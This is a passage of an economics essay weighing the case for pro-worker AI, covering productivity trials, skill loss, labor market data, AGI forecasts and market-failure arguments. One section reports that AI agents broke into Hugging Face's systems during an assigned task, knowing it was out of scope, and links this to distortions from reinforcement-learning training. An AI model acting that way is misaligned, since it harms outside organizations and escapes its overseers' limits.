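These numbers probably exaggerate the leveling. Agents with unusually bad ratings one month tend to do better the next, because some of them were just unlucky, and agents with unusually good ratings tend to do worse. Comparing agents with others from the same fifth who did not have the tool should remove this effect. But the estimated gain for the lowest fifth, 0.81, is almost identical to the raw rise in ratings among its agents who got the tool, from 2.18 to 2.98. That would mean equally low-rated agents without the tool hardly improved, which is hard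 to believe. The five effects also average about 0.16, four times the overall effect of 0.04, though the groups may not have equal weight.

Ni and colleagues suggest that the best agents did worse because, when they used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and kept customers waiting. Their customers were also more likely to return within ten minutes. This explanation does not depend on bad advice. The best agents used the suggestions least, and the suggestions these agents got matched the final category of the problem about as often as anyone else's. The evidence for the extra time in other chats is statistically weak, however, and the best agents were still beginners, so the trial can't show how the assistant would affect an agent with ten years' experience.

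Leveling also appears outside companies. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone did better with the assistant, and people with less education gained substantially more. But differences in education still affected performance in a follow-up task without AI, so the assistant had narrowed the gap in output more than the gap in knowledge. This matters for pay because an employer who owns such a tool can give the next applicant the same ability.

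### When people and AI decide together

AI advice has been less successful in some expert work. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues showed radiologists an AI system's predictions for chest X-rays. The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but on average its predictions did not improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same image.

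Vaccaro, Almaatoq and Malone found a similar problem more widely in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combinations tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating something.

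The earlier arithmetic helps explain this. If the tool is right 90 percent of the time and the technician 80 percent, exactly one of them is right in 26 percent of cases, usually the tool. The technician has to pick the right answer in more than 69 percent of these cases to beat the tool working alone, so anyone who trusts their own judgment a little too much will make the result worse.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite both studies only in their proposal for research grants, as evidence that good designs are difficult. The studies are more relevant to the premise that a fallible adviser can still be useful. People generally did better with AI than without it, which supports the premise but does not show that the expert is still worth having once the adviser is good. Both studies concern older systems. Newer ones may explain their advice better, but they are also more likely to outperform the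 user, which is when combinations of people and AI did worst.

### Learning, loss of skill and pay

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also argue that AI can help workers acquire expertise. Recent trials have had mixed results, and the difference seems to depend a lot on how people use the tool. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterward and did not finish significantly faster. But in a supervised experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week later.

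In both trials, people who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it do the work. But participants chose how to use it, so the more motivated may have asked for more explanations. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had requested AI help later solved 3.42 items per minute without AI, compared with 3.86 for people who had not requested it.

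In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues report randomized experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. After only 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it did worse than those who had never had it, and gave up more often. This happened mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. The paper also cites an experiment in which high school students who practiced math with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm.

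These were short experiments, mostly with people still learning the task, but there is some evidence that established experts can lose skill too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) discusses a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Before their clinics introduced AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The fall is a warning but doesn't prove that AI eroded their skill, because other things may have changed over the same period. If AI did erode it, that weakens the case for a fallible AI adviser, because doctors would gradually lose the ability to notice when the AI is wrong.

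A tool that gives hints is therefore probably better for a worker's expertise than one that gives answers. But hints take longer, and the employer pays for the extra time while the worker may take the skill to another job. The Companion's step-by-step prompts and Schneider's drafted reports are closer to answers than to hints.

Evidence on pay is scarcer than evidence on performance. The courier study measured what users of the tool earned, but the Alibaba trial measured speed and service quality. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compares companies before and after September 2025, when Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code. Companies whose work was more exposed to AI agents later advertised fewer jobs, but the pay they advertised did not fall. This is a correlation, and advertised pay can be misleading because the average can hold steady or even rise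 when companies cut hiring of beginners first, even if no individual job pays more.

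## Whether AI will soon do expert work without the experts

An AI adviser makes an expert more valuable only while the expert still adds something to the advice. Acemoglu and colleagues expect experts to keep doing so for a long time. They believe artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "distant" and that AI "is not ready to automate most expert work", because the stakes are often too high and the decisions too nuanced to leave to machines.

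The case for pro-worker AI depends on AI not taking over most expert work in the next ten years or so. The remark about readiness describes early 2026, and the one about AGI concerns machines that outdo people at everything, so neither makes this claim. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson come closest to it when they call full automation "a distant prospect for much decisionmaking work". Yet they also think AI will probably automate many core roles in coding and medical diagnosis. Both can be true if such roles make up a small part of expert work, but Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson do not estimate how small.

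### What survives if the prediction fails

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that society should also prepare for futures without AGI, whether or not the forecast is right. If society prepares only for AGI, they point out, people can use AGI as an argument against almost any long-term investment except AGI itself.

How far this gets them depends on the investment. Suppose a tool for experts brings a benefit of *B* a year for as long as the experts are needed. Let *r* be the discount rate and *h* the chance each year that AI makes those experts unnecessary. The tool is then worth roughly

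*B* / (*r* + *h*).

With a benefit of $1 million a year and a discount rate of 5 percent, the tool is worth $20 million if AI never replaces the experts. If the chance that AI replaces them is 10 percent per year, the tool is worth $6.7 million, and at 30 percent it is worth $2.9 million. A tool that costs $2 million is worth building in all three cases, but one that costs $10 million is worth building only in the first.

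So the fallback works well for software that an electrician can use next year, but less well for a long research program or a student considering ten years of medical training. By the same logic, society should also prepare for futures with AGI, and the essay has little on those.

### Medical diagnosis and reliability

Medical diagnosis is a good test of the prediction because it requires the kind of judgment that older software couldn't supply. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced the results of a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to act like a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

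The hardest test used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), the system got 83 percent right. General physicians got 22 percent right without help and 36 percent with textbooks and web searches. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians scored 47 percent.

The comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases, and they did not take part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

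Still, the gap is large enough to challenge the idea of AI as a fallible adviser. If the system and the physician made mistakes independently, the physician would be right and the system wrong in only 6 percent of the hard cases. A physician who used the system would have to pick the right answer in about 90 percent of disagreements to match the system working alone. Specialists would presumably have more to add. But Sizov also reports that much of the system's accuracy came from the general-purpose models underneath it, so the system is likely to improve whenever they do.

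AI can also reduce the demand for experts long before it can do their work alone. Suppose a consultation takes a doctor 20 minutes and checking an AI system's decision takes five. One doctor can then serve four times as many patients in the same time. Unless people want four times as many consultations, the health system needs fewer hours of doctors' time, even though a doctor still checks every case.

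Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson base their prediction more on reliability than on ability. That makes sense for long jobs, because small error rates add up. An AI system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 50-step job without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, the figure is 95 percent. This helps explain why a system can be impressive at single tasks and poor at whole jobs. It also means that a small improvement in reliability can make many more jobs suitable for automation. The calculation assumes that nobody catches mistakes along the way. In programming, automatic tests catch many of them, which probably makes coding easier to automate than most other expert work.

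### What has happened to jobs

If AI were already replacing experts on a large scale, their employment should be falling, most clearly in the kinds of work that AI does best. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that after late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, even among workers at the same firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) found a similar pattern at US companies that had adopted AI. Junior employment at these companies fell relative to other companies, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people.

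Other researchers found almost no effect on the labor market. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records. Two years after ChatGPT came out, using AI had not measurably changed earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) found that the US mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than when earlier technologies such as the internet arrived, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT.

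These findings are compatible. Young people in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a 13 percent fall among them would hardly affect a national average. Denmark also has a different labor market, and all four studies mostly predate the AI agents of 2026, which carry out tasks on their own. The more recent study of Claude Code, which found that exposed companies advertised fewer jobs, suggests the effect may have grown.

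AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations, but there is no good evidence yet that it has replaced experienced experts in large numbers. This is roughly what Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would predict. Hiring fewer beginners now could still lead to a shortage of experts in the 2040s, because today's beginners would have become experts by then. A company that uses AI for junior work saves money now, but other employers would bear part of the cost of a later shortage.

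### Acemoglu's 5 percent

Acemoglu has not changed his mind since the essay came out. Hemmadi (2026), in *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*, reports that in April 2026 he rejected predictions of widespread automation within a few years by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. In June he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, that companies would profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks in the near term. He expects AI to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by about 0.55 percent over a decade.

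These numbers go back to his paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which uses a simple approximation:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their value. He assumed that 23 percent of these would be profitable to automate within ten years, or 4.6 percent of the total. He took a labor cost saving of 27 percent from early trials and reduced it to a total saving of about 15 percent, because labor is only part of the cost of a task. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a gain of 0.7 percent. He then lowered this to about 0.55 percent because the trials had covered relatively easy tasks.

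The approximation is sensible, but the result depends almost entirely on the two inputs:

| Share of tasks affected | Cost saving | Productivity gain over a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 15% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 30% | 3% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |

Only the first row is Acemoglu's. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, and the savings came from trials with models from 2022 and 2023, which mostly helped people with their work. Models have become much cheaper and more capable since, so both inputs are probably too low for a forecast made in 2026. He repeated the old result in June without updating the inputs, which is a weakness.

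Acemoglu has reasons for thinking the trials are misleading. In *Not All Is Well with AI* (Acemoglu 2026), a World Bank presentation, he listed trials with large gains in programming, writing and consulting but called the overall results mixed. He told Lichtenberg that research concentrates on easy, well-defined tasks, and that current models can't gauge the mood in a room or connect distant ideas. In his view, very large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI".

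In a July essay, Acemoglu adds that adoption is slow. His example, as given in 虎嗅网's Chinese translation, *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a speech recognition program that was 95 percent accurate in 1997. Consumers got almost nothing from the technology for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, comparing AI to electricity and the internet.

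The estimate also counts only savings on existing tasks, so any gains from the new tasks that the essay advocates would add to the 0.55 percent. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that new tasks are "the real pathway to true human complementarity". His low number is a forecast of the gains from automation, and he could consistently expect more if companies build AI that creates new tasks.

Automation can harm workers even when it raises productivity only a little. In the model with a hundred tasks, automating five human tasks without creating new ones lowers labor's share of income from 60 to 55 percent. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson report a slightly larger fall in the national labor share from 1981 to 2016.

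### "Distorted intelligence"

In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (September 2026), Acemoglu gave a new reason to doubt that AI is approaching AGI. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organizations' systems. Acemoglu suspects that something is wrong with how the companies train AI, whereas many people took the incidents as a sign that it was becoming too powerful to control.

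A Norwegian translation, Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor uten å sørge for at bilen kan* (2026), explains the mechanism. Companies improve their models through reinforcement learning. A model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever scores well on narrow measures such as finished tasks, test results or user satisfaction. Training for one kind of task also changes the underlying model used for everything else, so each round may add a skill while distorting the model's behavior elsewhere in ways nobody can predict. Acemoglu compares the result to a car that has a good engine but steering and brakes that don't work.

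In one incident, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. In their logged reasoning, agents acknowledged that this was outside the intended scope, but went ahead because they saw no other way to finish the task and other agents were doing the same.

Acemoglu goes further and suspects that such a model is "a brittle house of cards" that will malfunction more as people demand more of it, though he accepts that nobody can be sure. If he were right, more training should make models worse in general, or at least less dependable. Microsoft's diagnosis study is evidence against this, since much of the gain in accuracy came from stronger underlying models, but one kind of test can't rule out the brittleness he has in mind.

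Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replies that the agents were "super AND distorted". He seems right that high ability and badly specified goals can go together, a combination that AI safety researchers have long worried about. But distortion matters to the essay's argument even when a system is very capable, because an employer can't safely leave an expert's work to an agent that will break into another company's computers to finish it. Somebody has to supervise the agent, which protects some expert jobs, but only while the problem lasts.

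### How soon others expect it

Forecasts of AGI vary widely, partly because people mean different things by it. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build an AI system too capable for people to control, and that doing so would take many more technical innovations. He was responding to Anthropic employees who feared that such systems could kill billions of people within a few years. But accountants and radiologists could lose their jobs to AI that falls short of superintelligence, so someone could agree with Newport and still expect AI to do most office work soon.

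The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Mathematics may be a poor guide to other fields, because a computer can check a proof but not a legal strategy or a lesson plan.

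The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate that Patel hosted, he gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Someone who starts work at 25 in 2026 will be 39 in 2040, so even this slower forecast falls well within most careers.

Neither these forecasts nor Acemoglu's deserves much confidence. Results like Microsoft's suggest that "distant" is too confident a description of AI that does most expert work under light supervision. The claim holds up better for machines that exceed people at everything, including physical work. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would have a stronger case if they dropped the forecast and relied mainly on the fallback.

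### Wages when machines can do all essential work

If the prediction does fail, the effect on pay matters. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) when they warn against technology that makes expertise unnecessary. Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, or compute. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy could not keep growing without it, and "supplementary" otherwise. Energy production is presumably bottleneck work, and live theater is probably supplementary.

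As compute becomes more plentiful, machines take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work. A worker's wage then approaches the value of the compute that could do the same job, since no employer would pay more than that for long. In a simplified version, let *Q* be the total amount of compute, *L* the number of workers and *q* the compute needed to replace one worker. If output is proportional to *Q* + *qL*, then

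labor share = *qL* / (*Q* + *qL*).

Suppose that all workers together are worth 100 units of compute. With 100 units of actual compute, they receive half of all income. With 900 units they receive 10 percent, and with 9,900 units 1 percent. Output grows fiftyfold between the first case and the last, but the wage stays the same. How high that wage is depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. If machines need little compute to do a job, the wage could be well below what the worker earned before.

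New tasks no longer help much in this world, because compute can do those too. A new kind of expertise might earn a premium until machines learned it, but it could not raise labor's share of income in the long run. The essay's way of raising the value of work therefore works only if people keep an advantage in at least some essential tasks. Otherwise, most of the income from growth goes to the owners of compute.

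## Why the market might build too little pro-worker AI

Even if experts stay useful for decades, governments may not need to act, because companies already have reasons to buy tools that make experts more productive. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this, calling pro-worker tools "arguably pro-firm tools as well". To make a case for policy, they have to show that companies mostly build something else, and that the cause is bad incentives rather than automation being the better product.

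### What people use AI for

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson have little evidence for their claim that companies mostly build other kinds of AI. They write that "no authoritative estimates exist" and rely on anecdotes, which suggest to them that much of the current effort goes into automating tasks and pursuing AGI.

The nearest thing to a measurement is the Anthropic Economic Index, for which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, classifies samples of anonymized conversations. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, as in "translate this document". It counts as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, asks for feedback or tries to learn something. In a January report, Anthropic (2026) gave these shares for its chat product:

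| | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

Augmentation rose slightly again by February 2026, according to a March report by Anthropic (2026). Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, however, Anthropic found automation patterns in 77 percent of use in 2025. That share then fell sharply between November and February, perhaps partly because much of the traffic by then came from Claude Code, a coding agent that splits a job into many small requests.

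These figures show whether people delegate to AI or work with it, not whether the AI is pro-worker. When a lawyer revises a contract with Claude over twenty messages, that counts as augmentation, even if the law firm then needs one paralegal fewer. Handing over all her paperwork counts as automation for an electrician, even if she spends the time saved on faults that nobody could fix before. The index also covers only one company's products and counts conversations, while the essay's claim is about investment.

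People who delegate a lot to AI don't seem to feel that it is replacing them. Anthropic (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage and found that those who delegated heavily were more likely to say AI was making their skills more valuable. These are self-assessments by people who chose to use Claude, and their gains may come at other people's expense. More than a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 percent chance of losing their job within a year.

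Evidence from inside companies is mixed too. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles around AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) covers the company itself, where by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of the jobs it was hiring for. But employees had also taken on "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of what the agents were doing. This looks a lot like a new task in the essay's sense, and it arose from automation without anyone setting out to build a pro-worker tool.

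It is plausible that most of what businesses build with AI is automation, but nobody has shown it. Most of the available numbers come from a company that sells AI.

### Rare tools and market failures

Pro-worker tools may be rare for ordinary reasons, such as being hard to build or less profitable than automation. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge this and add that a company expecting AGI within a few years has little reason to build tools for experts. They "doubt this is the whole story" but offer no evidence that would rule it out.

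The explanation Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson find compelling is market failure, which they define as "misaligned incentives". Economists usually define it more narrowly, as a case where those who make a decision ignore costs or benefits that fall on others, or where something else, such as market power, leaves society with less than it could have had. Gans holds the paper to this narrower definition. Economists concluded that fossil fuels were a problem because they could name what the price left out, the cost of pollution. Gans asks what the market fails to price in the case of AI, and finds no clear answer in the paper. He has a point about most of the causes it lists, but there is a good answer for one of them.

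### Automation that pays the firm but not society

Some workers earn rents, meaning they are paid more than they could earn in their next best job. Suppose a worker earns 30 and would earn and produce 20 elsewhere. A machine that can do her job costs 25. The firm buys it and saves 5, but society has spent 25 to free labor worth 20. The worker loses 10, of which 5 goes to the firm and 5 is wasted.

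| Cost of the machine | Does the firm buy it? | Firm | Worker | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | yes | +15 | −10 | +5 |
| 25 | yes | +5 | −10 | −5 |
| 35 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The market automates too much only when a machine costs less than a worker's pay but more than her labor is worth elsewhere. The firm counts her lost rent, the part of her pay above what her labor is worth elsewhere, as a saving, although she loses the same amount. Taxes that favor machines over workers would make the problem worse.

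The same gap can discourage new tasks. Suppose a new tool would create work worth 27 to the firm, but the firm would again have to pay 30 for a worker who could produce 20 elsewhere. Society would gain 7, but the firm would lose 3, so it doesn't create the work. Acemoglu and colleagues describe only the excessive automation, but they also need this argument to conclude that companies invest too little in tools that create tasks.

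If the worker and the firm can bargain freely, the waste disappears. The worker in the first example could offer to stay for 24, which would be better for both. But pay is often rigid. A national union contract or a licensing rule may set it, or the employer may pay extra so that workers have something to lose if they slack off.

Managers may also automate to weaken a union. Suppose a machine costs 31, one more than the worker it replaces, but the threat of further machines persuades ten remaining workers to accept 1 less each. The firm comes out 9 ahead. Society has spent 31 to free labor worth 20, and the 10 that the other workers gave up has only changed hands. This is a market failure in the strict sense too. But few private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so it can hardly explain the direction of a whole industry. (For some critics, the workers' weak bargaining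 power is itself the problem.)

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want to protect more than rents. In their research on rents, Acemoglu and Restrepo do not count the high pay of workers with specialized skills, or extra pay for dangerous or unpleasant work, as rents. If the worker earns 30 because her know-how is scarce and other employers would also pay her 30, a machine that costs 25 saves society 5. Yet in the essay's account, scarce know-how gives human work much of its value. The clearest market failure on the list therefore gives no reason to protect the aircraft technician or the screenwriter whose expertise a machine makes cheap, unless they also earn more than they could elsewhere.

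### How much lost rents have mattered

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, estimated how often US firms automated jobs that paid rents between 1980 and 2016. They divided workers into 500 demographic groups, as Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo did in their study of wages. They estimated how many tasks each group had lost using its members' distribution across 49 industries in 1980, how much of their work was routine, and how far robots, software and specialized machinery had lowered labor's share of income in each industry. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale had lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks.

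They then looked at who lost the most pay within each group. If automation only reduced demand for a group's work, pay should fall by about the same percentage for all its members. If firms instead target jobs with rents for automation, the better-paid members should lose more, because the worst-paid have no rents to lose. The data fit the second pattern. For every 10 percentage points of tasks that a group lost, pay fell by about 16 percent in the lower part of the group and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. The fall was smaller at the very top, which makes sense if machines can't yet do some of the jobs with the highest rents.

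As a check, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured rents more directly. They used pay differences between similar people in different industries and occupations, the pay people lost after a layoff, and two measures of how often people quit. Quit rates help because people rarely leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere, but may well leave one that pays extra only because it is unpleasant. Depending on the measure, the automated jobs had paid between 19 and 45 percent more than the workers' alternatives. Acemoglu and Restrepo settle on about 35 percent.

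They estimate that automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups. Lost rents account for 10 of those 52 points, which is about a fifth of automation's contribution and a tenth of the total rise. Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, an MIT News article on the research, misreads this and attributes about a fifth of the overall growth in inequality to lost rents.

Cheaper production raised total factor productivity by 3 percent over the 36 years, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of this, leaving a net gain of only 0.3 to 1.3 percent. The offset was so large because workers moved from jobs where an extra hour of work was worth a lot to jobs where it was worth less.

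A simplified version of their formula shows what the figure depends on. Let *ρ* be the rent in the automated jobs, relative to the group's average pay, and *π* the cost saving from the machines. Leaving out the way displaced workers compete for other groups' jobs, the share of the productivity gain that disappears is

*ρ* / ((1 + *ρ*) × *π*).

| Rent in automated jobs | Cost saving | Share of the gain lost |
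|---|---|---|
| 35% | 30% | 86% |
| 35% | 40% | 65% |
| 20% | 30% | 56% |
| 35% | 20% | 130% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the rent but assumed a cost saving of 30 percent. That figure comes from industrial robots in manufacturing, and they applied it to every industry because they had no detailed data on other technologies. If the true saving was 40 percent, automation raised productivity much more than they report, and if it was 20 percent, automation made the economy less productive. Their evidence that firms automated high-rent jobs is fairly strong, because several independent measures agree. The 60 to 90 percent estimate is much less certain, because it depends on the assumed saving.

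It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI. The data end in 2016, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found some signs that the effect had weakened over time, which would be expected if firms automate the jobs with the highest rents first. The study does not measure what managers want. In its model, firms buy whatever is cheaper and have no wish to weaken their workers. Acemoglu went further than the study when he told Dizikes that many managers might be happy to lose 1 percent of productivity if profits rose.

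### Developers and start-ups

If customers want automation, developers will build it. Any flaws in the customers' incentives then affect what developers build, but responding to demand is not a separate market failure. Acemoglu and colleagues grant that the market might correct itself in the longer run if pro-worker tools are a missed opportunity.

Path dependence might prevent such a correction. The leading AI companies have learned to build and sell automation software, and a new kind of product could take sales from their main business. Suppose a company earns $10 million from an automation product and could spend $5 million to develop a pro-worker tool that would earn $12 million but end sales of the old product. The company would earn only $2 million more, which is less than the development cost, so it doesn't build the tool. A newcomer with no old product to lose would build it, because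 the full $12 million would be new income.

Path dependence is therefore a lasting problem only if something stops newcomers. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, start-ups often build on the large companies' platforms and may find it most profitable to sell to them as well. The Hamilton Project reports that discussion at the essay's launch also covered established companies that buy promising start-ups. Buying them to shelve competing products is a familiar failure caused by market power and a matter for antitrust policy, but there may be no failure if the aim is to sell the products more widely. The essay has no evidence on which is more common for pro-worker tools.

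A better argument for path dependence, which the paper doesn't spell out, is that when one company works out how an AI tool can really help electricians, its competitors can use what it learned without paying for the research. Companies therefore invest too little in finding out. This is a true market failure, but it also applies to new kinds of automation. It is a reason to favor pro-worker tools only if they are harder to develop or easier to copy than automation tools, or if developers already know much more about automation.

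Path dependence is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology". If the same model can advise an electrician or replace a clerk, its developer is not locked into either use. Any lock-in must come from the products, sales teams and customer relationships built around the model, which are easier to change than the model itself.

### Workers who don't want to retrain

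Acemoglu and colleagues add that workers may resist tools that require new expertise and habits, or may lack the basic skills to use them. Companies then have less reason to develop or buy such tools. This seems plausible, but it isn't a market failure when a worker decides that a tool isn't worth learning, because the effort of learning it is real.

The market can provide too little training even when the training would pay for itself. Suppose a course costs 10 and raises the value of an electrician's work by 15 over her career. If she may soon take the skill to a competitor, her employer can expect to recover perhaps 6 and won't pay for the course. She would gain by paying for it herself, but she may not have the money, and banks don't accept skills as collateral. This problem is older than AI, and cheap training or loans would address it more directly than a different kind of software.

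The reluctance also somewhat weakens the theory's claim that new tasks create "only winners", because some of the people a new tool is supposed to help may reasonably prefer the job they already know.

### AGI as an ideal

The last cause on the list is ideological. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson write that the field of AI has aimed since its beginnings to build machines that can outthink people, and that computer scientists treat AGI as their highest goal. They think this influences what companies, researchers and funding agencies work on, even when other projects would be more useful. They cite Acemoglu and Johnson's 2023 book for the history.

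Ideals surely have some influence on what developers build. Researchers choose projects partly for prestige, and a model that wins a mathematics contest brings more prestige than a tool for custodians. But neither a preference for exciting work nor a wrong forecast is a market failure. If investors overestimate how soon AGI will arrive, they will lose money, and competitors who build useful tools in the meantime should profit.

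Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson count the belief that AGI is coming soon twice. Among the ordinary explanations for the lack of pro-worker AI, they list companies that expect AGI soon and so see little point in such tools. Among the misaligned incentives, they list the pursuit of AGI as an ideology. The two differ mostly in whether one thinks the forecast is reasonable, and they don't think it is.

It is also unclear whether the pursuit of AGI leaves workers with fewer tools. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians runs on a large language model, and companies pursuing AGI have done much to make such models better and cheaper. These companies compete with pro-worker projects for talented people, but they also supply the technology those projects need.

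### The social costs of losing a job

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson could have given Gans a second answer. A company that automates bears almost none of the harm from the family breakdown, drug abuse and early deaths that they link to job losses. Displaced workers suffer much of it themselves, but some falls on their families, their neighbors and taxpayers. This harm to others resembles pollution more closely than any market failure the essay lists, and the argument applies whether the lost pay was a rent or a reward for scarce expertise.

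However, this argument applies to more than AI. A town suffers just as much when a factory closes because of imports or bad management. Making employers pay more of the cost of layoffs would address all these cases, while a subsidy for pro-worker AI would address only the layoffs caused by AI, and only indirectly.

Two market failures, lost rents and the wider costs of job loss, are reasonably clear, but several others depend on facts nobody has established. The NBER abstract's "may lead to underinvestment" therefore fits the evidence better than the Hamilton Project abstract's "lead to".

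### When steering helps without a market failure

Governments might have good reason to influence the direction of technology even if markets were perfectly efficient. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) argue for this in *Steering Technological Progress* on the grounds that redistribution is costly.

Slides for an earlier version by Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) begin with a world where redistribution costs nothing. A planner chooses the technology *A* and each person's consumption *c*ᵢ in order to maximize

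Σ *θ*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ), subject to Σ *c*ᵢ = *F*(*ℓ*; *A*).

Here *u*ᵢ is a person's well-being, *θ*ᵢ the weight the planner gives it, and *F* the output from labor *ℓ* with technology *A*. The planner should pick whichever technology produces the most and then divide the output as desired. The planner has no reason to favor workers when choosing the technology, because it can send them money afterward.

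In practice, redistribution is costly. Taxes discourage some useful activity, and running benefit programs takes money. Suppose an automating technology produces 110, of which workers get 50 and owners 60, while a pro-worker technology produces 104, of which workers get 60 and owners 44. If redistribution is free, owners can give workers 12 of the automating technology's gains, and both groups will have more than under the pro-worker technology. If half of every transfer is lost, owners have to give up 20 to raise workers to 60. That leaves owners with 40, so they would do better with the pro-worker technology, and workers would do equally well. The two technologies break even when 37.5 percent of each transfer is lost.

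This agrees with Korinek and Stiglitz, who conclude that steering does more good when the social safety net is less efficient. It also partly answers Gans. Someone who cares about how income is distributed can favor steering without naming anything the market fails to price, but they have to show that steering costs less than taxing and spending. Acemoglu and colleagues don't make that comparison.

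Korinek and Stiglitz also judge innovations differently, asking how well each one complements labor, how much the affected workers earn compared with others, and how large a part labor plays in making the goods concerned. The essay's definition of pro-worker technology leaves out the affected workers' pay, so a tool that makes surgeons more valuable counts as much as one that does the same for custodians. Anyone who supports steering to reduce inequality should prefer the tool for custodians.

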